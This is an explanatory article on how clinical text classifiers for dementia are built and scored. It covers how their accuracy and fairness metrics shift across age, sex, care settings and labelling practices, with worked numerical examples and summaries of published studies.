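# Fairness of clinical text classifiers across age, sex and care settings: the case of dementia detection

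## What a dementia classifier reads and how it is scored

Dementia is a loss of memory, reasoning or other mental abilities severe enough to disrupt daily life. Its most common cause is Alzheimer's disease. A clinical text classifier for dementia is a program that reads clinicians' notes and labels each patient or note as "dementia" or "no dementia". The notes are stored in the electronic health record (EHR), a patient's digital file, alongside structured fields such as prescriptions, test results and diagnosis codes. A diagnosis code is a standard label for a disease, usually from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), that hospitals and clinics use for billing and record-keeping. Health systems can use a classifier to decide whom to invite for an assessment, and researchers can use it to count cases or recruit for trials. Its fairness depends on how its errors are distributed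 across patients, since it may detect dementia reliably in one group and miss it in another that differs in age, sex or place of care.

One reason to build such tools is that many people with dementia have no diagnosis. Aliberti, Avelino‐Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Undiagnosed dementia and mortality among older adults*, used national surveys from 2015 and 2016 that tested the memory, language and orientation of people aged 65 and over and asked how they managed daily tasks. Among those who met the study's definition of dementia, 45.1% in the United States and 76.1% in Brazil had no diagnosis reported by themselves or a relative. Some may have had a diagnosis in their records without knowing it.

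Diagnosis codes also miss people who have cognitive impairment. In *An Electronic Health Record Algorithm's Performance to Identify Cognitive Impairment* (2025), a primary care study, reviewers found cognitive impairment in the records of 45 older patients. A rule based on ICD codes and dementia drugs identified 27 of them (60%), along with nine patients whose records showed no impairment. Clinical notes often contain evidence of impairment that the codes lack. For *Automated Medical Records Review for Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia* (2024), Wei, Buss and colleagues had a neurologist read records from two Boston hospitals. Of 2,813 patients with neither a relevant code nor a dementia drug, 522 had dementia or mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable decline that does not yet prevent independent living. The team had sampled for likely cases, so this is not a rate to expect elsewhere.

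Clinicians' notes mostly describe cognitive symptoms and seldom mention formal tests. In *Real-World Insights Into Dementia Diagnosis Trajectory and Clinical Practice Patterns* (2025), words for cognitive symptoms appeared in notes before the dementia diagnosis, but the names of standard cognitive tests were so rare that the researchers left them out of the analysis. The descriptions are also sparse. In *Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records*, Wang, Amariglio and colleagues (2026) studied 15,750 older patients with normal cognitive test scores. In the year before the test, 13.8% of the patients had a concern about memory or thinking in their notes, but only 1.2% of the 605,177 notes contained one.

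### From a note to a flag

Suppose a 78-year-old woman sees her family doctor about her blood pressure. The doctor types: "BP improved. Daughter reports she repeats questions and missed two bills. Denies memory problems. Cared for husband with dementia until last year." Her record contains no dementia code or dementia drug.

A common first step is a keyword search, so that the model doesn't have to process most of the text. Tyagi, Magdamo and colleagues (2021), in *Using Deep Learning to Identify Patients with Cognitive Impairment*, searched the notes of patients over 60 at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, for 18 terms such as "memory", "dementia" and "Alzheimer", and extracted an 800-character passage around each match. The invented note contains two matches, and the passages around them also include the daughter's remark. If the doctor had recorded only that remark, in a telephone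 message, no keyword would have matched and the classifier would never have received it.

An older method of turning the passages into numbers, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), counts how often a word occurs in a passage and multiplies the count by ln(N/n), where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 passages, a single occurrence of "patient", a word found in 9,000 of them, gets a weight of about 0.1, while a single occurrence of "repeats", found in 100, gets about 4.6. A logistic regression multiplies each weight by a coefficient learned from expert-labelled examples, adds up the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Wei and colleagues built a model this way, and its most influential feature was the word "dementia".

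Word counts don't show who has the disease. The TF-IDF model that Tyagi and colleagues trained wrongly marked passages such as "Patient is caregiver for wife who has dementia", and the mention of the invented patient's husband would raise her score in the same way. A transformer model computes the numbers for each word from the words around it, so "dementia" gets different numbers in "husband with dementia" and "history of dementia". The team fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a transformer pretrained on intensive-care notes, and it reached an accuracy of 0.93 on held-out passages, compared with 0.84 for the TF-IDF model. Both figures probably overstate the models' accuracy, because the team had labelled many passages automatically from fixed phrases such as "no memory concerns" and included passages of that kind in the test set.

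Large language models can work from a written instruction instead of thousands of labelled passages. Wang and colleagues cut notes into sections of up to 300 words and prompted Med42-v2-8B, a model tuned on clinical text, to answer yes or no on whether a section mentioned a cognitive concern and to copy out the relevant words. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rechecked the notes that Med42 had marked. The recheck raised the share of correct marks from 64.7% to 93.5%, and the pipeline still caught 95.7% of the concerns that human readers found in 500 test sections. The test oversampled sections that Med42 had marked, so the share caught across all the notes is probably lower. Most of the missed concerns were indirect references, such as "memory unit", or local shorthand. *A GPT‐4o‐Powered Framework for Identifying Cognitive Impairment Stages in Electronic Health Records* (Leng, He and colleagues, 2025)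 describes a method for classifying whole patients. GPT-4o summarised each person's notes, summarised those summaries, and sorted 1,002 people into unimpaired, MCI or dementia. Agreement with expert labels had a weighted kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

When a model scores passages, a rule has to combine the scores into one answer per patient. Tyagi and colleagues counted positive passages and set the cut-off at two. Under this rule, someone with forty visits has many more chances to reach the cut-off than someone with three. Hong, Magdamo and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Language Processing to Detect Cognitive Concerns in Electronic Health Records*, split each patient's notes into long windows and took the most common answer, so the daughter's one remark could be outvoted by routine notes. Tyagi and colleagues had no expert labels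 for whole patients, so their 0.93 applies only to passages, and the accuracy of the patient-level flags remains unmeasured.

The last step is to apply a threshold to the score. If the invented patient scores 0.30, a threshold of 0.5 leaves her unflagged. Shao, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of probable dementia cases in undiagnosed patients*, combined notes, codes and other structured data from US veterans and chose a threshold of 0.061, which would flag her. They estimated that this threshold caught 82.5% of the undiagnosed cases that specialists would find by reading the records and correctly left 83.2% of the other patients unflagged. Tyagi and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest accuracy, while Collyer, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual‐stream algorithms for dementia detection*, preferred extra false alarms to missed cases.

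### The question and the answer key

Papers on dementia detection mix three tasks, and the right answer for the invented patient depends on the task. If the aim is to find dementia that a clinician has already diagnosed, for a register or a prevalence count, the right answer is "no dementia", because she has no diagnosis. Collyer and colleagues worked on this task in Victoria, Australia, using hospital notes and structured data including codes. A model for this task can rely on the word "dementia" in the notes.

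If the aim is to find undiagnosed dementia, the right answer for a patient with no dementia code may still be "dementia", and only an assessment or a careful reading of her whole record could settle it. Shao and colleagues trained their model on the three years before each veteran's first dementia code, using matched veterans with no code for comparison, and then had specialists read the records of 120 of the uncoded veterans. In *Detection of emergency department patients at risk of dementia through artificial intelligence* (2025), 17% of the patients an algorithm flagged had probable undiagnosed dementia. Scoring the algorithm against codes alone would count all of these patients as false positives.

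Predicting later dementia is harder still, and the correct label for the invented patient depends on her future record. *CARE-AD* (2025) uses several language-model agents to assess different kinds of signs and symptoms in years of notes. Its accuracy was 0.53 when forecasting Alzheimer's disease ten years before the first diagnosis code, compared with 0.26 to 0.45 for single models. A high score for recovering existing diagnoses therefore does not show that a model can find undiagnosed patients or forecast new cases.

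Every task needs a reference label, the answer that a model learns from or is scored against. Diagnosis codes are cheap to obtain and cover millions of people, but they contain only what a clinician recognised and entered. In a chart review, a clinician reads the record and decides whether the patient has the condition. This catches uncoded cases but still depends on what somebody wrote. A research diagnosis is based on examining and testing the person, so it doesn't depend on the record, but it is expensive. The specialist memory-clinic diagnoses that Collyer and colleagues used come close to that standard, but only for people who reached the clinic. *Measuring mild cognitive impairment using routinely collected health‐care data* (2026), a guide for clinical trials, states that a label extracted from codes or notes reflects only documented mild cognitive impairment. If clinicians diagnose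 or document the condition less often in one group, the label will undercount cases in that group.

The choice of label also biases comparisons between models. Hong and colleagues found that a model using only codes and drugs identified 59% of patients with cognitive concerns, while three models that read notes identified 76% to 85%. The experts who supplied the labels had read the same records, which favours models that read notes, and the test had only 77 patients. Of the 14 patients the code-based model missed, six had dementia and eight had milder problems.

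### Scoring 1,000 patients

*Natural language processing of electronic health records for early detection* (Shankar, Bundele and Mukhopadhyay, 2025), a systematic review of 18 studies, reported a median sensitivity of 0.88 and a median specificity of 0.96 for detecting cognitive impairment. The table below applies these medians to 1,000 invented patients, 100 of whom have dementia (a prevalence of 10%).

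| | Dementia | No dementia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 88 | 36 | 124 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 864 | 876 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with dementia whom the model flags (88 of 100, or 0.88). Specificity is the share of patients without dementia whom the model leaves unflagged (864 of 900, or 0.96). Positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of flagged patients who have dementia (88 of 124, or 0.71). A doctor who receives a flag cares most about the PPV. Here, about three flags in ten are false alarms despite the high specificity, because patients without dementia outnumber those with it nine to one.

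These three measures depend on the threshold. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with dementia scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The table has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the model produced only flags and no finer scores, it would order 76,032 pairs correctly, tie on 13,536 and get 432 backwards, for an AUC of 0.92. Finer scores usually order many of the tied pairs correctly. In the study by Collyer and colleagues, adding notes to structured fields raised the AUC from 0.853 to 0.951.

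A model can rank patients well and still misestimate their risk. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If the 124 flagged patients had an average predicted risk of 0.71, the prediction would match the 88 cases among them. An average of 0.90 would imply about 112 cases, and a clinic that planned its appointments on that figure would expect 24 more cases than there are. The AUC would not change if the order of the scores stayed the same, because it depends only on that order.

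The review's median sensitivity and specificity are pooled across studies, so perhaps no single model achieved both. The 18 studies ranged from 199 to 535,814 patients, half relied on diagnosis codes as the reference label, and few checked accuracy within subgroups. Shankar and colleagues also found that accuracy varied with the stage of disease. The medians were 0.91 and 0.97 for established dementia, but 0.76 and 0.89 for MCI and early disease. At the same 10% prevalence, the lower pair would give 76 correct flags and 99 false ones per 1,000 patients, a PPV of 0.43.

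### What "fair" can mean

The same 1,000 patients might include 60 women and 40 men with dementia, and 450 healthy people of each sex. If the model flags 56 of the women and 32 of the men with dementia, and wrongly flags 18 healthy people of each sex, its overall sensitivity is still 0.88.

One definition of fairness requires equal sensitivity, meaning that people with dementia have the same chance of being flagged in each group. The classifier fails it here, because it flags 93% of women with dementia but only 80% of men with dementia. A second definition requires equal specificity, and the classifier meets it, because it flags 4% of healthy people in each group. A third requires a flag to be equally likely to be correct in each group, and the classifier fails it, because 76% of flagged women have dementia, against 64% of flagged men. For risk scores, the matching requirement is that a predicted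 risk of 30% should correspond to an observed rate of 30% in each group. These requirements can conflict when dementia is more common in one group than in another.

*Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High‐Risk Patients in Primary Care* (Barnes, Karliner and colleagues, 2025) tested eRADAR, an algorithm that uses structured EHR data and no notes to identify people at risk of undiagnosed dementia. The trial offered a "brain health" visit to patients whose scores fell in the top 15%. At the University of California, San Francisco, the researchers widened the cut-off to the top 20% for Black patients so that sensitivity would be equivalent. This put equal sensitivity ahead of a single cut-off for everyone, and a wider cut-off usually means more visits for people who turn out to be well. Assessment was still unequal. Only about 30% of the patients contacted completed a visit, and at both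 sites completion was markedly lower among Black and Asian patients than among non-Hispanic White patients.

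## How the mix of patients changes a score

Suppose a model finds 90% of dementia cases among patients over 75 and 60% among patients under 75. At a hospital where 80% of the people with dementia are over 75, its overall sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84. At a general practice where only half of the people with dementia are over 75, it is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75, even though the same model finds the same share of cases in each age group.

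Pooled sensitivity is the average of the groups' sensitivities, weighted by each group's share of the people with dementia, so a group with few cases has little effect on it. Pooled specificity is weighted in the same way, by each group's share of the people without dementia. Suppose a new version of the invented model finds 95% of the older cases but only 45% of the younger ones. The hospital's overall sensitivity rises from 0.84 to 0.85, so a team choosing between versions by that figure would pick the new one, even though it misses more than half of the younger patients with dementia. At the practice, the same change lowers overall sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.70.

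PPV can change much more, even when sensitivity and specificity are the same for every patient. The table shows this for two invented groups of 1,000 people, using a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 for both.

| | 5% prevalence | 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with dementia | 50 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 240 |
| False flags | 95 | 70 |
| PPV | 30% | 77% |

A flag multiplies the odds of dementia by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which is 8 here, so the odds after a flag depend on the odds before it. Odds of 5 to 95 become 40 to 95, while odds of 30 to 70 become 240 to 70. Dementia is more common at older ages, so a doctor has less reason to trust a flag on a 66-year-old than one on an 86-year-old, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same at both ages.

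### What a pooled AUC can hide

The AUC also depends on the mix of patients, so an AUC measured in one place may not hold in another. Having ten times as many healthy patients leaves it unchanged if they are the same kind of people, but it can change if they are a different kind.

A test set might contain 1,000 younger patients, 100 of whom have dementia, and 1,000 older patients, 400 of whom have it. A useless classifier could ignore the notes and give every older patient a score of 1 and every younger patient a score of 0. Pairing each of the 500 patients who have dementia with each of the 1,500 who don't gives 750,000 pairs to rank.

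| Pair | Number of pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Older with dementia, younger without | 360,000 | correct |
| Younger with dementia, older without | 60,000 | wrong |
| Both older | 240,000 | tied |
| Both younger | 90,000 | tied |

With ties counting half, the score gets 525,000 of the 750,000 points, an AUC of 0.70. Within each age band its AUC is 0.50, the same as guessing, so the better-than-chance result comes entirely from pairs with one patient in each band.

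Kallus and Zhou (2019) show in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* that the pooled AUC is a weighted average of every within-group AUC and every cross-group AUC. A cross-group AUC is the probability that a person with the condition from one group outranks a person without it from another. Each AUC is weighted by its share of all pairs of one person with the condition and one without. In the example, 56% of the pairs cross the age bands, so most of the pooled AUC measures how the model ranks older people against younger people.

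Cross-group pairs can also lower a good model's pooled AUC. Suppose two clinics have equal size and prevalence, and the model has an AUC of 0.90 within each. Doctors at the first clinic write much longer notes, and the model scores all of their patients above everyone at the second. Half of the pairs are then within a clinic, a quarter are cross-clinic pairs ranked correctly because the patient with dementia is at the first clinic, and the remaining quarter are ranked wrongly. The pooled AUC is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.70. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) describes this effect of inconsistent rankings between clusters. The age-only score has the same pooled AUC, yet this model would be very useful to either clinic working alone. Only a pooled AUC of 1 removes the ambiguity about performance within groups, since every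 within-group and cross-group AUC must then also be 1, by the decomposition in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022).

Reporting a separate AUC for each group is not enough either, because it doesn't show how patients in one group rank against patients in another. Kallus and Zhou trained a heart-risk model on 4,658 people from the Framingham study, and its AUC was 0.768 within each sex. But a man who had the outcome outranked a woman who did not 79.5% of the time, while a woman who had it outranked a man who did not only 73.7% of the time. This matters when a health system ranks everybody on one list. If a clinic invited the top 15% of patients on the invented age-only score, as the eRADAR trial did with its own scores, all 300 invitations would go to older patients and none to the 100 younger people with dementia.

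Researchers can remove the lift from age by choosing controls of the same ages as the cases. If 80% of the people with dementia are older, then 80% of the controls should be too. Correct and wrong cross-band pairs then each make up 16% of the total and cancel out, and the age-only score falls to an AUC of 0.50. *Characterizing subgroup performance of probabilistic phenotype algorithms within older adults* (Banda, Shah and Periyakoil, 2022) used this design at Stanford. It identified 16,998 patients with dementia by keywords and clinical codes and matched them to as many controls by age, race, gender and length of record. Matching on length of record guards against another shortcut, because people with dementia may have more notes. But because half of the matched sample has dementia, any PPV from it is far too high for ordinary practice. A clinic also needs to know how well the model sorts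 patients of all ages, and the AUC from a matched sample measures something narrower.

A group can also have a lower AUC because its members have similar risks. Suppose a model's predicted risks are exactly right for everyone. Among 1,000 younger patients, 900 have a risk of 5% and 100 have a risk of 55%, so 100 have dementia. Among 1,000 older patients, 500 have a risk of 30% and 500 have a risk of 50%, so 400 have dementia. The AUC is 0.75 for the younger group and 0.60 for the older one. The older patients' risks are closer together, and no other scores based on the same information would give a higher AUC. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) notes that when a model is moved to a new setting, its AUC may fall because more patients there have risks near 50%, and the model may be as good as before. Better information about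 the older patients might still help separate those with dementia from those without, so the lower AUC is worth investigating even when nothing is wrong with the model.

### Why the fairness criteria conflict

Equal sensitivity, equal specificity and equal PPV all sound like reasonable demands. When prevalence differs between groups, a model that makes some correct flags and some false ones cannot meet all three. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this with an identity that links them. Write p for prevalence and FPR for the false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity:

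FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

The identity follows from counting flags among N people. There are sensitivity × p × N correct flags, and (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for each correct one. Dividing the total number of false flags by the (1 − p) × N people without the condition gives the FPR.

Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.80 in each of two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people. At 5% prevalence, it makes 40 correct flags and about 27 false ones among the 950 people without dementia, an FPR of 2.8%. At 30% prevalence, it makes 240 correct flags and 160 false ones among the 700 people without dementia, an FPR of 22.9%. A person without dementia is about eight times as likely to be falsely flagged in the higher-prevalence group. In the table above, sensitivity and specificity are equal across groups instead, and the PPVs are 30% and 77%.

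Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that the score's false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants, and the maker of COMPAS replied that its PPV was equal across races. Both were right, which was possible because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% among Black defendants and 39% among White defendants.

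Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without any threshold. They set three conditions:

- calibration within groups;
- balance for the positive class: people who have the condition get the same average score in each group;
- balance for the negative class: people who don't have it get the same average score in each group.

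A score can satisfy calibration, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal prevalence. If a score is calibrated, its average in a group equals the group's prevalence, p. If people with the condition average y and people without it average x, then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). Balance for the positive class requires y to be the same in both groups. If y is 0.60, x must be about 0.02 at 5% prevalence and about 0.17 at 30%, so balance for the negative class fails. The two values of x are equal only when y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

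The theorem applies however the score is computed, so it covers doctors' estimates as well as software. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or prevalence is nearly equal between groups. Neither is true for dementia, as prevalence rises steeply with age and the notes don't fully show who has it.

The conflict matters when deciding whether to give the model the patient's age. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out what an ideal model does when groups differ only in prevalence. Without group membership as an input, its sensitivity and specificity are equal across groups, but its predicted risks are miscalibrated within them. Adding group membership calibrates the risks but makes the error rates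 differ between groups.

If the notes supply only a yes-or-no sign with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, 445 patients in the two groups from the table of PPVs have the sign, and 280 of them have dementia. A model without age gives each of the 445 a risk of 63%, which is too high for the low-prevalence group and too low for the other. A model with age gives those in the low-prevalence group a risk of 30% and those in the other group 77%, and both are correct. But at a threshold of 50%, the model with age flags nobody in the low-prevalence group, so sensitivity there drops from 0.80 to zero even though the risks are more accurate. A lower threshold would restore the flags but cause more false alarms.

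Mathematics alone can't settle which criterion should give way. Kleinberg and colleagues made no recommendation, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The choice should take into account what a flag leads to. Chouldechova analysed cases in which a high score brings a harsher penalty, so false positives caused the harm. A dementia flag usually leads to an offer of assessment, so a missed case seems the more serious error, which favours equal sensitivity. But false flags still cause worry and use up appointments, and the group that receives more of them bears more of that harm.

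### Four changes that move different metrics

Patients in two places, or in two subgroups at one place, can differ in several ways, and each kind of difference affects the scores differently. The table shows the effect of each kind on its own.

| What differs | Sensitivity, specificity and AUC | PPV | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence alone | hold | moves | moves |
| Kind of patient, fully described by the model's inputs | move | moves | holds if it was right for every input |
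| How clinicians write notes | can move | can move | can move |
| What the label means | measured values can mislead | measured values can mislead | measured values can mislead |

Sensitivity is measured only in people who have dementia and specificity only in people who don't, so a change in prevalence alone alters neither. The probability that a flagged patient has dementia does depend on prevalence. A model that learned to assign flagged patients a 77% risk where prevalence was 30% will still assign 77% where prevalence is 5%, although only 30% of flagged patients there have dementia. The model therefore has to be recalibrated for the new setting.

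van Amsterdam ties this pattern to the direction of cause. Dementia causes symptoms, and symptoms prompt notes, so a classifier that looks for existing dementia infers a cause from its effects. In this direction, a change in patient mix is a change in how common the cause is, and AUC holds while calibration moves. Forecasting runs the other way, from present characteristics to a future disease. There a change in mix is a change in those characteristics, so calibration holds and AUC moves. van Amsterdam checked part of this in a registry of heart-disease models. Between the original study and later tests, AUC varied about eight times as much for forecasting models as for diagnostic ones, although the registry supplied only 16 tests of 11 diagnostic models. It had no calibration figures to compare.

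If a model's AUC and calibration both stay stable when it moves to a new hospital, the two hospitals probably have similar patients, which makes the test an easy one. For a diagnostic model, a stable AUC with a shift in calibration is better evidence of robustness. Van Amsterdam concedes that this pattern is less clear in real classifiers, because they often combine symptoms with risk factors such as age, which precede the disease.

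Dementia has no sharp boundary, and people whose decline lies close to the diagnostic threshold are the easiest to misclassify, so accuracy depends on how many of them a sample contains. Shankar and colleagues reported median sensitivities of 0.91 for established dementia and 0.76 for MCI and early disease. A model with both sensitivities would have an overall sensitivity of 0.88 in a clinic where 80% of cases were established dementia and 0.82 in one where 40% were.

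Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, illustrate it with an imagined test for bacterial infection. In a study that compares 40 hospital patients who have the infection with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In a study of the general population, they are 72% and 92%. At the 10% prevalence of an ordinary practice, the PPV would be 78% using the first study's figures and 50% using the second's, so a doctor who relied on the first study would overrate the test even after correcting for prevalence. Accuracy can also vary when prevalence stays the same. In a simulation in *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods*, accuracy was close to 100% in samples of very ill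 and very healthy people, but much lower in a sample of in-between people with the same 50% prevalence.

Simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues suggest that a test developed among hospital patients will usually lose sensitivity and gain specificity in primary care. But in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025) compared 13 tests before and after referral to a specialist and found no consistent pattern. For the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short questionnaire that clinicians use to screen for dementia, pooled sensitivity was 0.10 higher before referral and specificity was 0.07 lower, the opposite of what the simulations suggest. So a health system can't use a fixed rule to adjust published figures for its own patients.

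The patients in a dataset are seldom a random sample of the people the model will be used on. Pfohl and colleagues show that an ideal model with access to group membership still works well in the wider population if entry to the dataset depends only on the group or only on the model's inputs. If entry depends on both the disease and the group, the model can be calibrated in the data but miscalibrated in the population, by a different amount for each group, and this can't be detected from the dataset alone. Memory-clinic records may have this problem, since reaching the clinic may be harder for some groups.

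**How notes are written.** Two invented clinics each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have dementia of the same severity. Doctors record a cognitive symptom for 90 of the 100 at the first clinic and for 60 at the second. At each clinic, a model flags 90% of the dementia patients with a recorded symptom, none of the other dementia patients and 36 people without dementia. Its sensitivity is 0.81 at the first clinic and 0.54 at the second, and its PPV is 0.69 and 0.60. Among unflagged patients, 2% at the first clinic and 5% at the second have dementia. Pfohl and colleagues call this type of difference presentation shift. In text, it could come from local shorthand, templates, shorter visits or an interpreter's summary, all of which are unrelated to the disease itself.

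**What the label means.** This change is the hardest to see because it introduces errors into the labels used for scoring. Suppose two clinics again have 1,000 patients each, with 100 true cases at each clinic. Doctors enter a dementia code for 90 of the cases at the first clinic and only 50 at the second. One model flags 80% of the true cases at both clinics, coded or not, along with 30 healthy people at each. Its true PPV is 80 out of 110, or 73%, at both clinics. Scored against codes, its PPV is 65% at the first clinic and 36% at the second, because the uncoded cases it correctly flags count as false alarms. Another model has learned the local coding habits and flags exactly the patients with codes. Its sensitivity and PPV against codes are 100% at both clinics, but it finds 90% of the true cases at the first and 50% at the second.

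An audit against codes would therefore rate the unfair model as fair and the fair one as unfair. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) makes this argument about medical images. It applies wherever researchers split one dataset at random into training and test patients, because both parts then have the same faults in their labels. Automatic labelling can produce the same fault. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives the example of a language model that extracts disease labels from radiology reports less accurately when the reports are in some languages.

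A model is more likely to learn a group's labelling errors if it can tell who belongs to the group. Jones and Glocker trained models on medical images after relabelling a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, then tested them on correct labels. When the group was hard to recognise from the images, accuracy did not fall significantly, apparently because the model applied what it had learned from the correctly labelled group to everyone. Accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further as the group became easier to recognise. A classifier could tell sex from retinal photographs with an AUC of only 0.64, but from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.98 or more. Age and sex are probably also easy to recognise from clinical notes, which tend to give the patient's age and use "he" or "she" throughout.

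### What a gap between groups means

Most research on fairness in clinical AI looks for differences in performance between groups. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) reviewed 272 papers for *Towards Clinical AI Fairness*. In 184 of them, researchers compared accuracy or error rates between groups, and in nine they assessed calibration. Some researchers treated a difference in performance as evidence of bias, though the cause was usually unclear.

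Pfohl and colleagues argue that this inference is unreliable in both directions. They argue that even a model that is as good as the data allow, built on plentiful and representative records, will generally score differently in each group if disease or risk is distributed differently across groups, as it is wherever health inequalities exist. Suppose a model finds 90% of established dementia and 60% of early dementia in both sexes. If 80% of the men with dementia in a clinic have established disease but only 50% of the women do, sensitivity is 0.84 for men and 0.75 for women, entirely because of the difference in stage.

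Equal scores do not prove that a model is fair either. The model that copied each clinic's coding habits had perfect and equal scores. A developer can also close a gap by making the model worse for the group it served better, which is known as levelling down. If the model from the start of the section found 60% of the cases in patients over 75 instead of 90%, its scores for the two age bands would be equal, but no younger patient would benefit and a hospital with 800 older cases would miss 240 more of them.

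Pfohl and colleagues propose choosing a variable that might explain the gap, reweighting the patients so that its distribution matches between the groups, and checking whether a difference remains. In the example, giving the men the same mix of stages as the women lowers the men's sensitivity to 0.75, and the gap disappears. If a gap had remained, something other than stage would have contributed to it, which could be chance if a subgroup had few cases.

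A gap that disappears after reweighting can still be harmful. Reweighting can't show whether a model detects early dementia as well as possible or detects it poorly for everyone, a limit that Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. Adding training notes from early cases might raise the 60%, which would benefit women more than men. The choice of variable also involves a moral judgement. Adjusting for stage treats the difference in stage as neutral, but if the men have more advanced disease because their doctors diagnose them later, the adjustment removes part of the inequality that the audit was meant to find. Jones and Glocker argue more generally that every measure of bias rests on assumptions about what causes what in the data, and on an ethical view of which causes are acceptable.

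Researchers took both positions in a dispute over chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three datasets. They found that the models more often labelled ill patients as having "no finding" when the patients came from historically underserved groups. The team defined bias as a difference in performance between groups and concluded that the models underdiagnosed these patients.

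Bernhardt and colleagues replied that the study's design could not separate underdiagnosis by the model from differences among the patients. In one of the datasets, the share of images with no finding was 7% to 9% among White, Asian and Black women over 40, and 14% to 21% among those under 40. A single threshold across such groups will produce unequal error rates even if the model processes every image in the same way. Software extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports, and it agreed only moderately with radiologists on "no finding". Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) raised a related objection in a separate letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

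The reply to this criticism is that a patient whom a model wrongly marks as healthy gets no treatment when it is most needed, whatever statistical mechanism caused the error. Bernhardt and colleagues grant that the consequences could be equally harmful. In the invented clinic, the model misses one in four women with dementia and about one in six men, and the harm to the women it misses is no smaller because the difference is due to stage.

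The two sides are mostly answering different questions. An unequal miss rate, measured against trustworthy labels, is enough to show that one group bears more of the errors, and a health system that uses the model is responsible for that burden. Deciding whether the model is faulty, or what would help, also requires knowing the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues note that developers can address differences in prevalence or in the make-up of the groups by resampling or reweighting the training data or by adjusting thresholds. Faulty labels need relabelling. In the coding example, the model that copied the codes scored perfectly at both clinics, so its scores would give no reason to adjust the thresholds. Someone would have to read the charts of uncoded patients at the second clinic to find the 50 it missed.

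## Audits by age, sex, race and neighbourhood

The most direct way to look for unequal errors is to score a finished model separately on each group of patients in one health system. Few teams have done this for dementia models that read notes. The closest match is *Evaluating Sociodemographic Bias in an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Detect Cognitive Impairment* (Magdamo, He and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract about a model called Decipher-AI.

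### Decipher-AI

A team at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston built Decipher-AI to screen primary care patients for undiagnosed cognitive impairment. A language model turns the text of a patient's notes into numbers, and a second model combines these with structured data to estimate the probability that the patient is impaired. Decipher-AI's AUC in development was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.00).

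Magdamo and colleagues audited the model on 22,000 primary care patients aged 65 or older from Mass General Brigham. They sampled at random within each racial and ethnic group so that there would be enough patients in the smaller groups to score. The model received three years of each patient's data, ending at the first diagnosis or, for patients without one, at the latest visit. A patient counted as impaired if the record contained a dementia-related diagnosis code. The AUC was 0.80 (0.79 to 0.81). At the threshold with the highest accuracy, sensitivity was 0.75 and specificity was 0.68.

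The fall from 0.98 to 0.80 probably has more than one cause. The interval around 0.98 is wide, which suggests a small test set. The audit's task was also harder, because data that stop at the first diagnosis will seldom contain the clinician's own conclusion, and the word "dementia" is the strongest clue in a note. Undiagnosed patients whom the model ranked highly counted as errors, so 0.80 may understate how well it finds the people it was built for. The figure is not unusual for the field. In the six studies with an AUC in the review by Shankar and colleagues, the values ranged from 0.67 to 0.98, with a median of 0.86.

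In a practice of 1,000 older patients, 100 of them with dementia, a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.68 would produce 75 correct flags and 288 false ones, for a PPV of 21%. The test sample probably had a much higher prevalence. At 10% prevalence, a model is most accurate when it flags hardly anyone. The reported threshold is more accurate than flagging nobody only if at least 30% of patients carry the label, assuming the team chose it on this sample and accuracy means the share of correct answers.

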